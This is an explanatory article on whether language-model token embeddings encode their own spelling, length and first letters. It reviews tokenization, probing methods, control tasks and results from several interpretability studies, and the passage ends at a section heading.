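# What subword token embeddings encode about their own spelling

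## How tokens hide their letters, and how a probe looks for them

Before a large language model processes text, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts it into subword tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and passes the model a number for each one. The model looks up a learned vector for each number, called the token embedding, and all its later computation starts from those vectors. This process doesn't give the model a token's letters. Yet researchers have trained small classifiers on the embeddings alone and recovered which letters a token contains, which letter comes first, how long the token is, and sometimes its entire spelling.

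Researchers disagree about how much these results show. Some think the embeddings encode the spelling, while others think they encode only part of it, mainly the length and first letter, and that later layers of the model supply the rest. A more sceptical view is that the classifiers partly detect grammar and other features that correlate with spelling.

### From a word to a vector

Several of the spelling studies use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its tokenizer turns the text "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 and 995, according to *GPT-2*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for language models. The number 995 stands for " world", including the space before the word. This step removes the letters, because the model receives only the numbers.

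GPT-2 contains a table with 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary. In the smallest version of the model, each row has 768 entries. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains that a token's number is a lookup key into this table. The row it retrieves is all the information the rest of the network receives about that token. The rows start as small random values, and training adjusts them, together with the model's other weights, to improve its predictions of the next token. Row 995 therefore starts with no trace of the spelling w-o-r-l-d, and any trace a researcher later finds there must have come from training.

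The embedding of " world" is row 995 wherever the token occurs. Each of the 12 layers in the smallest GPT-2 then computes a new vector at every position in the text, called the hidden state, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. If someone types a space in front of "Hello world", the first token changes from 15496 to 18435, while " world" is still 995. The embedding of " world" stays the same, but its hidden state after the first layer changes because a different token now comes before it.

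A token's spelling, like its embedding, is the same in every sentence; " world" always has the same five letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, gave this as their reason for searching the embedding table. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, started from the same hypothesis but then searched the hidden states as well.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts text

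Most of the models in this literature split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists BPE as the most popular tokenization method in its library, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 are among the models that use it. BPE began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation, where systems with a fixed list of words had no good way to handle words outside the list.

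BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through a tiny corpus in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The pair u + g occurs 20 times (in "hug", "pug" and "hugs"), more than any other pair, so BPE merges it first.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The five words after the merge |
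|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

Each line is a merge rule, and the ranked list of rules is the tokenizer. To cut a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the rules in the order it learned them. "Bug" becomes b + ug, and "unhug" becomes un + hug. Learning stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the designers chose. GPT-2 starts from 256 bytes, the basic units of stored text, so about 50,000 of its 50,257 tokens come from merges. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces.

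In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues noted that plain BPE wasted places in the vocabulary on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They barred merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, but allowed a space to merge with the word after it. The tokenizer first turns the space into a visible marker, Ġ, so lists of GPT-2's vocabulary show " Hello" as "ĠHello". "Hello" and "ĠHello" are separate tokens, numbers 15496 and 18435, each with its own row in the embedding table.

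The marker also affects where a word breaks. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of "dictionary", which is one token after a space but two, d + ictionary, without one. In running text the word nearly always follows a space, so the merges that include the marker were frequent enough to build the full word. The pair d + ictionary, with no marker, was evidently too rare to get its own merge rule. Without a space, the plural becomes d + iction + aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d + icion + ary. These strings look nearly the same to a reader, but the model gets sequences of numbers with little or nothing in common. This variability may itself be one of the ways models learn spelling.

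### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's vectors. For spelling, they can get the correct answers from the tokenizer's files, which list the string for each token number. They take at least a few thousand tokens, pair each embedding with its answer ("contains an a" or "does not"), and train the probe on the pairs. The embeddings stay frozen during training.

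The simplest kind is the linear probe. Suppose that embeddings had three entries instead of 768. A linear probe then has three weights and one extra number, the bias. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Let the weights be (2, −1, 0.5) and the bias −0.3, and let the question be whether the token contains an "a". For " cat", with the invented embedding (0.6, 0.2, −0.4), the total is

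2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5,

and the answer is yes. For " dog", with the embedding (−0.1, 0.5, 0.8), it is

2 × (−0.1) − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.6,

and the answer is no. Training consists of shifting the weights and the bias, a little at a time, until the answers come out right as often as possible.

The three weights form a vector in the same space as the embeddings, and the more an embedding points along that vector, the higher the total. This is why people say a linear probe finds a "direction" for a property. MW and JB describe the same construction at full size in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has embeddings of 4,096 entries, so each probe has 4,096 weights and a bias. If there are 26 possible answers instead of two, the probe has a set of weights for each letter and picks the letter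 with the highest total.

A linear probe cannot detect some patterns. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and a letter is present exactly when the entries have opposite signs, so (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are "yes" while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are "no". Whatever the weights, the probe's totals for the two "yes" vectors add up to twice the bias, and so do its totals for the two "no" vectors. The "yes" totals therefore cannot both be positive while both "no" totals are negative. An MLP probe (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) can detect this pattern because it computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and then takes a weighted sum of the results. Here it could compute the first entry minus the second and the second minus the first, set any negative result to zero, and add the two. This gives 2 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no".

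The choice between a linear probe and an MLP matters in practice. MW and JB found that linear probes could predict whether a token contains a given letter almost as well as the MLP probes that Kaushal and Mahowald had trained on the same model. Hiraoka and Inui worked with other models and tried to predict the letter at a given position. They got nothing usable from a linear probe and switched to an MLP.

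### Held-out tokens and controls

An MLP is flexible enough that, given enough examples, it may memorise that a particular vector goes with "yes". Its score then reflects the probe more than the embedding.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well probes can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag, so a probe could do well only by memorising. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while an MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP's near-perfect score on the real task is therefore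 much weaker evidence about ELMo than it appears to be. The measure is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether a probe has read the relevant structure or something spurious.

Probes could learn the random tags because the same words appeared in training and in testing. Spelling studies avoid this overlap by training the probe on one part of the vocabulary and scoring it only on tokens from the rest.

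Related words can cause a subtler leak. If "dog" is in the training set, "dogs" is an easy test item because the two embeddings are probably close together. Itzhak and Levy therefore ran a strict version of their test. For every test token, they removed its 20 nearest neighbours from the training data, along with every token that shared its lemma, or dictionary form. If "diving" was in the test set, "diver" could not be in the training set. Kaushal and Mahowald likewise kept all English tokens with the same lemma on the same side of the split.

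Both pairs of researchers also ran a control in which they trained the same probe on the same labels but replaced the embeddings with random vectors. The probe's score in this control comes from letter frequencies and the design of the test, so the finding is the gap between this score and the score with the real embeddings. A random vector lacks information about a word's grammar and meaning as well as its letters, so the gap may not be due to spelling alone.

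### Four questions and their chance levels

The scores in this literature are not comparable with one another until one knows what guessing would earn on each test.

*Letter presence* is a yes-or-no question, with one probe for each of the 26 letters. The correct answer is usually "no", so a probe can score well by always predicting "no". For example, MW and JB counted 46,893 all-letter tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, of which 4,266 begin with S, the most common first letter. A probe for "begins with S" that always predicted "no" would be right 91% of the time, and one for the presence of a z would be right even more often. Kaushal and Mahowald balanced the classes by randomly discarding "no" tokens until half of the remaining tokens contained the letter, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

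They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (how many of the reported positives are right) with recall (how many of the true positives the probe found). Suppose 100 tokens contain the letter and 100 do not, and the probe flags 90 tokens, 80 of them correctly. Precision is 80/90, recall is 80/100, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.84, or 84 on the scale these papers use. On a balanced set, flipping a coin gives about 50. The random-vector controls for the English models scored between 47 and 54.

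In the *N-th letter* task, the probe predicts the letter at a given position and is scored by accuracy. The baseline should be the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter at that position. In GPT-J's vocabulary, always answering S for the first letter would be right 9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for random guessing among 26 letters, and the baseline is higher at any position where one letter is more dominant. Hiraoka and Inui trained a separate probe for each of the first five positions, using lowercase tokens of at least five letters that begin a word, so that every token had a letter at every position. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, tested up to ten positions, counting from both ends of the token. Both studies split the vocabulary into ten parts, held out each part in turn and averaged the results.

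Predicting the *whole spelling* is far harder, because there are almost 12 million possible strings of five letters alone. Itzhak and Levy built a probe for this called SpellingBee, a small character-level language model. It receives one embedding and writes out letters one at a time, each conditioned on the embedding and the letters so far. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. Their stricter score, exact match, is the share of tokens spelled without error. With random vectors, it was zero.

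Exact match gives a near miss the same score as gibberish, so the paper also uses chrF, which measures the overlap of short letter sequences. For example, SpellingBee rendered " metals" as " metrys". Ignoring the leading space, the two strings share four of six single letters, two of five adjacent pairs (me, et) and one of four triples (met). chrF combines such counts into a score out of 100. The baseline is 7 rather than zero, because a probe with no spelling information still learns what English looks like and produces strings such as "hoviders" that overlap with real words by chance.

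*Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that even a simple linear regression can find a direction for *length*, the number of characters in a token. Hiraoka and Okazaki used an MLP and scored it by mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between predicted and true length. The chance level for this score depends on the vocabulary, because a probe that ignored the embedding would do best by always predicting the average length, and its error would equal the variance of the lengths. For three tokens of 3, 5 and 7 letters, that error is about 2.7. Hiraoka and Okazaki also rounded the predictions to whole numbers and computed an F1 for each length, weighted by how common the length is. If the most common length covered a fifth of the tokens, always predicting it would give a weighted F1 of only about 7 out of 100.

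### Recoverable is not the same as used

A score well above these floors shows that spelling can be recovered from the embeddings. The embeddings of tokens that contain a letter differ in some regular way from those of tokens that don't, and a classifier trained on thousands of labeled tokens can find the difference. But the researcher adds the probe, which is not part of the model. In the toy example, the weights (2, −1, 0.5) separate " cat" from " dog", but the model's own layers may take quite different sums of those three entries, and the difference the probe detects may have no effect on anything the model writes.

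A low score is also ambiguous. The information may be absent, or it may be encoded in a pattern that this kind of probe cannot detect, as in the case of the opposite signs. To learn whether a model uses the letters, researchers have to alter the embedding, for instance by removing its component along the probe's direction, and check whether the model then spells differently.

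## The view that embeddings hold the spelling

On this view, a token's row in the embedding table contains most of the information needed to spell it, so a probe can recover the letters without running any of the model's layers. Itzhak and Levy wrote that models learn the letters of their tokens "to a surprising extent". Kaushal and Mahowald came to much the same conclusion in 2022 with a simpler test, and MW and JB then found that even linear probes could recover the letters. The models were small by present standards. The largest, GPT-J, dates from 2021 and has 6 billion parameters, while most of the others date from 2019 and have at most a few hundred million.

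### Writing out a whole token

SpellingBee, Itzhak and Levy's probe, writes a token out one character at a time. Given the embedding e of "cats", it assigns the correct spelling a probability equal to this product, in which P(a | e, c) is the probability of an "a" after the "c":

P(c | e) × P(a | e, c) × P(t | e, c, a) × P(s | e, c, a, t).

During training to raise this product, SpellingBee always receives the correct earlier letters. In the test, it receives its own earlier guesses instead and picks the most probable character each time, so one early mistake can cause errors in the rest of the word. It must also produce the marker for a leading space. Itzhak and Levy repeated the procedure with ten random splits of each vocabulary and averaged the scores.

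| Embeddings | Year | Parameters | Exact match | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 2019 | 125 million | 27.3% | 44.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 2019 | about 350 million | 31.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT2-Medium | 2019 | about 350 million | 32.9% | 51.6 |
| AraBERT-Large | 2020 | about 350 million | 40.9% | 62.3 |
| Random vectors | – | – | 0.0% | 7.0 |

RoBERTa and AraBERT learn by filling in masked words, whereas GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token. AraBERT is trained on Arabic text and the other two on English. The embeddings held spelling information under both kinds of training and in both languages.

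Exact match counts a token as wrong if any letter is wrong, so a score of a third of the vocabulary can reflect much higher accuracy on individual letters. If the letters of a six-letter token were predicted independently, each would have to be right about 83% of the time for a third of such tokens to be spelled correctly. Accuracy also depended strongly on token length. With RoBERTa-Large, SpellingBee reproduced most tokens of two to four characters and did worse on longer ones. It also failed on many single characters, probably because a lot of these are rare symbols, such as φ, that it never had to write in training.

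Most of the wrong spellings partly matched the right ones. Itzhak and Levy examined 100 errors from their strictest test, in which SpellingBee had not trained on close relatives of the test tokens. " Reed" came out as " Redd", " Stab" as " Stamb" and " break" as " breach". A few were much further off. SpellingBee produced "wive" for "find", and "DEFIC" for "CLOSE", which matched only in capitalization and length.

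The SpellingBee probe was not trained on the test tokens, so it could spell them only if embeddings relate to letters in much the same way across the vocabulary. It learned a good part of that relation from a few thousand training tokens. This is the main reason to think the embeddings contain the spelling and the probe does not just memorise it.

But some of each correct answer comes from the probe. SpellingBee learns what English words look like, so if a vector encoded only the first six letters of " Catholic", the probe could probably guess the last two. The random-vector control shows that the probe can't spell tokens from its knowledge of English alone, but not how many of the letters in a correct answer came from the vector.

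AraBERT's lead has at least two possible explanations, and Itzhak and Levy left open which is right. Arabic expresses a lot of grammar through changes in the form of a word, which may make spelling more useful for the model to learn. AraBERT's tokens are also shorter, and short tokens are easier to spell.

SpellingBee recovered far less spelling from GloVe, a much simpler model from 2014 that gives each word a single vector based on the words that tend to occur near it, and has no further layers. On whole words, SpellingBee spelled 2.0% of GloVe's vocabulary exactly, against 43.0% for RoBERTa-Base. GloVe's chrF was 13.6, not far above the control's 8.0. Since GloVe vectors carry a good deal of meaning and grammar, this counts against the idea that SpellingBee gets the letters from meaning and grammar alone. The comparison is imperfect because GloVe's vectors have 300 entries to RoBERTa-Base's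 768, and GloVe never trains on pieces of words.

Another comparison is harder to reconcile with this view. SpellingBee spelled only 28.2% of CharacterBERT's words, compared with 43.0% of RoBERTa-Base's, even though CharacterBERT (2020) builds each word's vector from its letters and RoBERTa never receives them. Itzhak and Levy attribute this to RoBERTa placing similar words close together, which lets the probe use the spellings of similar words it has already seen. When they removed similar tokens from the training data, CharacterBERT moved ahead, and RoBERTa-Large's score on its full vocabulary fell from 31.8% to about 18%. The unfiltered scores are therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much spelling SpellingBee gets from a token's own vector.

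### Testing letters one at a time

Kaushal and Mahowald used the easier letter-presence test, on which random vectors score close to 50. They trained MLP probes and averaged the scores over five splits of each vocabulary.

| Embeddings | Year | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2021 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 84.3 |
| BERT, cased | 2019 | 78.5 |
| BERT, uncased | 2019 | 77.5 |
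| GloVe, 300 entries | 2014 | 67.6 |
| GloVe, 100 entries | 2014 | 66.0 |
| LXMERT | 2019 | 62.4 |

In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) argue that GPT-J's 93.7 is the score for the letter z alone. They measured an accuracy of 88.0% over all letters. GPT-J, GPT-2 and uncased BERT ranked in the same order in their results.

Kaushal and Mahowald took the ranking as a sign that larger models trained on more text learn more about characters. Model size cannot be the only factor, because RoBERTa scored roughly 8 points higher than BERT even though the versions they tested are about equally large. They suspect the tokenizer also matters, since RoBERTa uses GPT-2's, which splits a word into different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it. LXMERT, which was trained on images along with text, scored lowest, below even GloVe.

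They then looked more closely at GPT-J, where the probes found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. Recall kept falling by about one percentage point per position, but it was still above chance for letters ten or more places into the token. This is some of the best evidence that the embeddings contain more than a first letter. Alphabetical lists, which put words with the same first letter side by side, are one possible source of spelling knowledge, but if they were the only source, the probes would find a letter easily at the start of a token and miss it elsewhere.

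The probes scored above 93 on J, W, X, Q and Z, and between 83 and 86 on the vowels U, A, O and E. They also did better on short tokens than on long ones, as in SpellingBee, which makes sense because the vector of " be" has only two letters to encode.

Even a perfect score on this task would not show that embeddings encode full spelling, because the probes test only which letters a token contains, not their order or how many times each appears. "Art", "rat" and "tar" have the same answers to all 26 questions, and so do "lose" and "loose".

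A second experiment came closer to testing order. Kaushal and Mahowald trained a probe to predict from the GPT-J embeddings of two tokens whether one contained the other, as "some" contains "ome". For each true pair, they made a false one by replacing the shorter token with another of the same length that the longer token did not contain. The probe reached an F1 of 86.6, compared with 70.0 for a control that used random vectors. The control scored so high because some strings, such as "en", occur inside other tokens far more often than strings like "emies", and a probe can learn which strings are common without any spelling information.

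Kaushal and Mahowald concluded that a probe can use the character information for more complicated tasks than finding single letters. But their test can't establish that the probe uses letter order. A randomly chosen three-letter token will usually contain a letter that "some" lacks, so a probe that compared only the two sets of letters could reject most of the false pairs. A stricter test would use false pairs in which the longer token contains all the letters of the shorter one, but in a different order, such as "emo" and "some".

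The letter-presence result also held outside the Latin alphabet. Kaushal and Mahowald ran the same experiment on tokens in four scripts from multilingual BART, a 2020 model with 610 million parameters and one vocabulary for many languages.

| Script | Embeddings | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 81.4 | 45.7 |
| Latin | 81.0 | 39.1 |
| Devanagari | 78.6 | 50.8 |
| Arabic | 76.4 | 51.9 |

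The ranking of the scripts means little, since the Arabic score had a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The test was also easier than the English one, because these tokens could not be grouped by lemma, and related words may have ended up on both sides of the split. Still, the gap to the control is at least 24 points in every script, so the effect is not limited to English spelling.

### A direction for each first letter

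MW and JB's linear probes came close to these MLP scores on GPT-J. This strengthens the case somewhat, because each layer of the model also starts by taking weighted sums of its input. If a linear probe can extract a property from an embedding, the next layer could in principle extract it the same way.

They had hoped to compare the probes with GPT-J's answers, but the model was bad at the letter-presence question. Its one-word answers tended to indicate that every word contained every letter. So they switched to first letters, which GPT-J can output in a single step, and trained 26 new linear probes on questions such as "does this token begin with P?". These scored even better than the letter-presence probes.

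A yes-or-no probe doesn't directly say which of the 26 letters comes first. To get a single answer, MW and JB ignored the biases, compared the token's embedding with all 26 probe directions and chose the closest. Their measure of closeness was cosine similarity,

cos(e, w) = (e · w) / (length of e × length of w),

where e is the embedding, w is the probe's weight vector, and e · w is the probe's total without the bias. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

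Suppose embeddings had only two entries and " peace" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The calculation below uses three invented letter directions.

| Letter | Weights w | e · w | Length of w | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 4) | 4.8 | 5 | 0.96 |
| S | (12, −5) | 6.6 | 13 | 0.51 |
| A | (−4, 3) | −1.4 | 5 | −0.28 |

S has the largest value of e · w, but only because its weight vector is long. Dividing each value by the length of its weight vector gives the correct letter, P. GPT-J's 26 weight vectors also differ in length, from about 87 for X to 134 for D.

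The biases would also distort the comparison. All 26 are negative because only a minority of tokens begin with any given letter, so a probe gives a positive result only when the signal is strong. A token can therefore test negative on all 26 probes and still have a closest direction.

The angles are much less clear-cut in 4,096 dimensions than in this example. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/64, or 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096). MW and JB found that a token's embedding tends to point very slightly towards the direction for its first letter and very slightly away from the others. For most tokens, only the highest of the 26 cosines was positive.

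That small difference was enough to pick the right letter for 46,275 of the 46,893 all-letter tokens, or about 98.7%. Given two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J named the first letter correctly for about 96.7% of a sample of more than 20,000 tokens. MW and JB pointed out that a model with access to the 26 directions could match GPT-J's performance just by taking such products and comparing them.

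They also sorted the whole vocabulary by closeness to each direction. The 2,132 tokens closest to the S direction all begin with S, and they make up half of all tokens that begin with S. For K, the first mistake comes after 546 of the 555 tokens that begin with K. It comes much sooner for some vowels. For I, it comes after 165 of 2,929.

The directions also carry some information about later letters. When MW and JB ranked all 26 directions for a single token, those for letters later in the token often came high on the list. They also trained linear probes for second and third letters, opening pairs such as "ch", and the number of letters, with "varying degrees of success", but gave no scores for these. They suggested that a spelling procedure based on enough such directions could be about as accurate as GPT-J's own.

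### Scores on tokens the probes had already seen

The 98.7% is not comparable with the scores of SpellingBee or of Kaushal and Mahowald's probes. MW and JB calculated both it and their F1 scores on the entire all-letter vocabulary, including any tokens the probes had trained on. They reported no results for held-out tokens. They acknowledged that the probes might have overfitted by learning peculiarities of individual training tokens. This didn't trouble them much, because they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses these directions, and they tested that separately by editing the embeddings.

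The number of adjustable weights is a real weakness for the claim that embeddings hold the spelling. The 26 directions have 106,496 weights between them, more than two for every token in the test, so they could fit many tokens individually. The risk is greatest for rare letters. Only 78 tokens begin with X, and in 4,096 dimensions one can almost always find a direction that singles out 78 given vectors, even if their tokens have nothing in common.

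The letter-presence results give a hint of this. The linear probes beat Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs on J, Q, X and Z, the four least frequent letters, even though an MLP can represent anything a linear probe can. MW and JB thought overfitting might be the reason.

Twenty-six directions can sort GPT-J's existing vocabulary by first letter almost perfectly, but this figure doesn't show how well they would sort tokens left out of training. Rerunning the test on held-out tokens would answer that and take little compute.

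The nearest held-out results come from newer models. Hiraoka and Inui tested MLP probes on unseen tokens from LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all released in 2024, and got the first letter right more than 80% of the time. Their linear probes failed, which is hard to reconcile with MW and JB's success. The models and the selection of tokens were different, but part of the discrepancy may be that MW and JB scored their probes on tokens the probes had already seen. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained linear first-letter probes and scored them only on a held-out 20% of tokens. But their probes read the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, and the model's layers may have added information that the embeddings lack.

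*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check on current models, covering 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers placed each word in a sentence that didn't ask about its spelling, and trained linear probes on the word's own tokens at several depths, starting with the embeddings. No test word appeared in the training data. They compared the probes with the best score obtainable from simple facts about the word, such as its length or its letters in no particular order, which is a higher bar than random guessing.

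The probes cleared this bar for both the first and last letters in all 16 models. For the first letter, the bar was 46%, and the probes averaged about 97% when they could use the best layer. The embeddings alone accounted for a little over half of the gain over the bar, which works out to an accuracy of roughly 73%. For the last letter, the bar was 55% and the best-layer average was 86%. The embeddings accounted for about three-quarters of that gain, for an accuracy of roughly 78%.

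These results, from linear probes tested on unseen words, support the view that embeddings hold more than first letters. But Acharya and colleagues held out words, not tokens, and many words consist of several tokens. If a training word and a test word both end in the token "ing", a probe can learn from the first that this token's vector goes with a final g, and give the same answer for the second. The authors acknowledge that part of the last-letter score may come from recognising tokens in this way, and that splitting the data by token would show how much.

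## The view that embeddings hold the length and the first letter but not the full sequence

Probes are much worse at identifying the letter at a given position than at detecting whether a letter occurs in a token. Hiraoka and Okazaki could recover the length of most tokens from the embeddings of LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, but only about half of the letters by position. Hiraoka and Inui then found that in newer models the first letter was much easier to recover than the letters after it. On this view, an embedding encodes a token's length and first letter, and the model has to get the rest of the spelling elsewhere, presumably from its later layers.

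### Three tests on 12 models

Hiraoka and Okazaki tested three older methods that give each word a single vector (Word2Vec, FastText and GloVe), five subword models trained mainly on English, three Japanese models, and CANINE, which processes text one character at a time. They trained MLP probes for three tasks.

Two of the tests were the length test and the N-th letter test, which counted letters from both ends of the token. In the third, the substring test, the probe received two embeddings and predicted whether one token contains the other, as "word" contains "ord".

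| Embeddings | Length, squared error | Length, F1 | Substring, F1 | N-th letter, from front | N-th letter, from back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 9.48 | 26.9 | 99.68 | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| FastText | 2.18 | 30.2 | 99.62 | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| GloVe | 4.43 | 19.1 | 98.25 | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| BERT, cased | 1.48 | 41.7 | 99.63 | 39.5% | 26.4% |
| T5-base | 1.61 | 27.9 | 99.83 | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.35 | 75.4 | 99.93 | 51.4% | 41.9% |
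| Swallow-7B (Japanese) | 0.21 | 83.4 | 99.94 | 49.9% | 38.9% |

The length result is the clearest of the three. A squared error of 0.35 means a typical error of 0.6 characters, so rounding the prediction to the nearest whole number usually gives the right length. For Word2Vec, the typical error is 3.1 characters, which may be little better than guessing the average length every time.

Hiraoka and Okazaki took this as a sign that large models trained on a lot of text store length better. The comparison is inexact, though, because each model has its own vocabulary. Word2Vec's consists of whole words, some long, while LLaMA2's includes many short pieces. Japanese tokens tend to be even shorter, which probably helped Swallow. The scores may also be noisy. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B, the same model with further training, had a length F1 of only 61.0, although its N-th letter scores were almost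 identical to the original's.

The models were much worse at stating word lengths than the probes were at predicting them. Hiraoka and Okazaki had LLaMA2 complete the sentence "The number of characters in {WORD} is..." for 1,000 common words, and took the number from 1 to 20 that the model scored highest. The F1 was 3.5 for LLaMA2-7B and 21.1 for the chat version. Probes on the same models' output vectors for whole words reached 52.5 and 46.3, on a longer list of words that should have been harder.

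### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths

Language models often have to continue text wrapped at a fixed width, though they rarely have to state the length of a word. To predict the next line break, a model needs a count of the characters already on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted most breaks correctly.

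The character count starts in the embedding table. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the embeddings represent token lengths from 1 to 14 characters. In the three dimensions that captured most of the variation between lengths (70%), the lengths lay along a roughly circular curve that also rises and falls, with neighbouring lengths close together. The researchers also found features in the first layer that respond to short, medium or long tokens, with some overlap. None of these features responded to certain common tokens, perhaps because the model has separate features for those tokens that include their length.

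Attention heads then combine the lengths. An attention head is a part of a layer that takes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified head that could count characters. It gives each token since the last line break a small weight, say 0.1, and gives the line break whatever weight is left. The line break contributes zero to the output, and each token contributes its length. After tokens of 3, 4 and 6 characters, the output is

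0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.3,

which is a tenth of the 13 characters in the line. If the next token has 5 characters, the output rises to 1.8. This works for up to ten tokens, after which there is no weight left to assign.

The real heads use a cruder method, which is mostly to estimate how many tokens the line has, multiply by the average token length of about four characters, and adjust for unusually short or long tokens. One head in the first layer puts all its weight on the line break for about the first four tokens, while its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once all its weight has moved to later tokens, its default estimate is about 40. The estimate drops to between 10 and 35 if those tokens have fewer than four characters, and rises above 40 if they have five or more. Other heads switch in the same way at different distances from the line break.

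The combined output of five such heads accounted for 93% of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers accounted for 97%. Much of this accuracy could come from counting tokens alone, since the token lengths only correct that count.

When the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that holds the running count, the model's predictions got much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. So the model uses the count, which depends partly on token length. This is good evidence that the model uses the length information in its embeddings, though the experiment altered the running count and not the embeddings.

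A reader of *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* tried altering the embeddings of a much smaller model, pythia-70m. Removing the single direction that best predicts token length had little or no effect on where the model broke lines. Someone replied that the same kind of edit had a large effect in another model. If pythia-70m also represents length along a curve, removing one direction would leave most of the information in place.

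Acharya and colleagues found less evidence that embeddings encode length. Their linear probes predicted a word's length no better than a baseline given which letters the word contains. This baseline is demanding because a word with eight different letters must have at least eight characters. Many of their words also consisted of several tokens, and they gave the probe either the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. Averaging the vectors of a four-letter token and a three-letter token does not directly indicate a total of seven letters. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a single token's embedding encodes that token's length.

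### Why a substring score of 99 means little

Every model in the substring test scored above 98, including Word2Vec, which did poorly on the other two tests. Hiraoka and Okazaki concluded that embeddings contain information about which strings a token includes, and that models learn this fairly easily. But almost all of the score comes from pairs whose right answer is "no".

The probe was trained on equal numbers of true and false pairs, then tested on all possible pairs of held-out tokens, where true pairs are very rare. A six-letter token contains at most 20 shorter strings (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2, for lengths one to five). Each might be in the vocabulary both with and without a leading space, which makes 40. If 16,000 tokens are shorter than six letters, then at most 0.25% of the six-letter token's pairs with them are true.

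The weighted F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", weighted by how often each is the correct answer. A probe that always answered "no" would get 0 for "yes" and 99.87 for "no", so its weighted score would be

0.0025 × 0 + 0.9975 × 99.87 = 99.6.

That is about what Word2Vec, FastText and BERT scored.

The scores do show that the probes learned something. A probe trained on balanced pairs but given no useful information would answer "yes" about half the time and score far below 99. LLaMA2-7B's probe scored 99.93, so it can't have accepted more than about 0.14% of the false pairs.

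But a probe could reject false pairs this reliably without any information about letters. When one word contains another, the two are often related, like "teach" and "teacher", and Word2Vec gives related words similar vectors. A probe that accepted only pairs with similar vectors would correctly reject nearly all the false pairs. It would miss the "ear" in "heart", but true pairs are so rare that missing all of them would lower its accuracy by less than half a point.

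The N-th letter scores are another reason to doubt that the probes could find substrings almost perfectly. A model's vocabulary includes single letters and many pairs of letters. A probe that could reliably tell which of these occur in "word" would find "wo", "or" and "rd", which together give the order of the letters. Accuracy on the N-th letter test should then have been far higher than 51% with the same embeddings.

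More useful figures would be the share of true pairs that the probe found and the share of its "yes" answers that were right. Kaushal and Mahowald's version of the test uses equal numbers of true and false pairs, so it is a better measure of what embeddings encode about substrings.

### Which letter stands where

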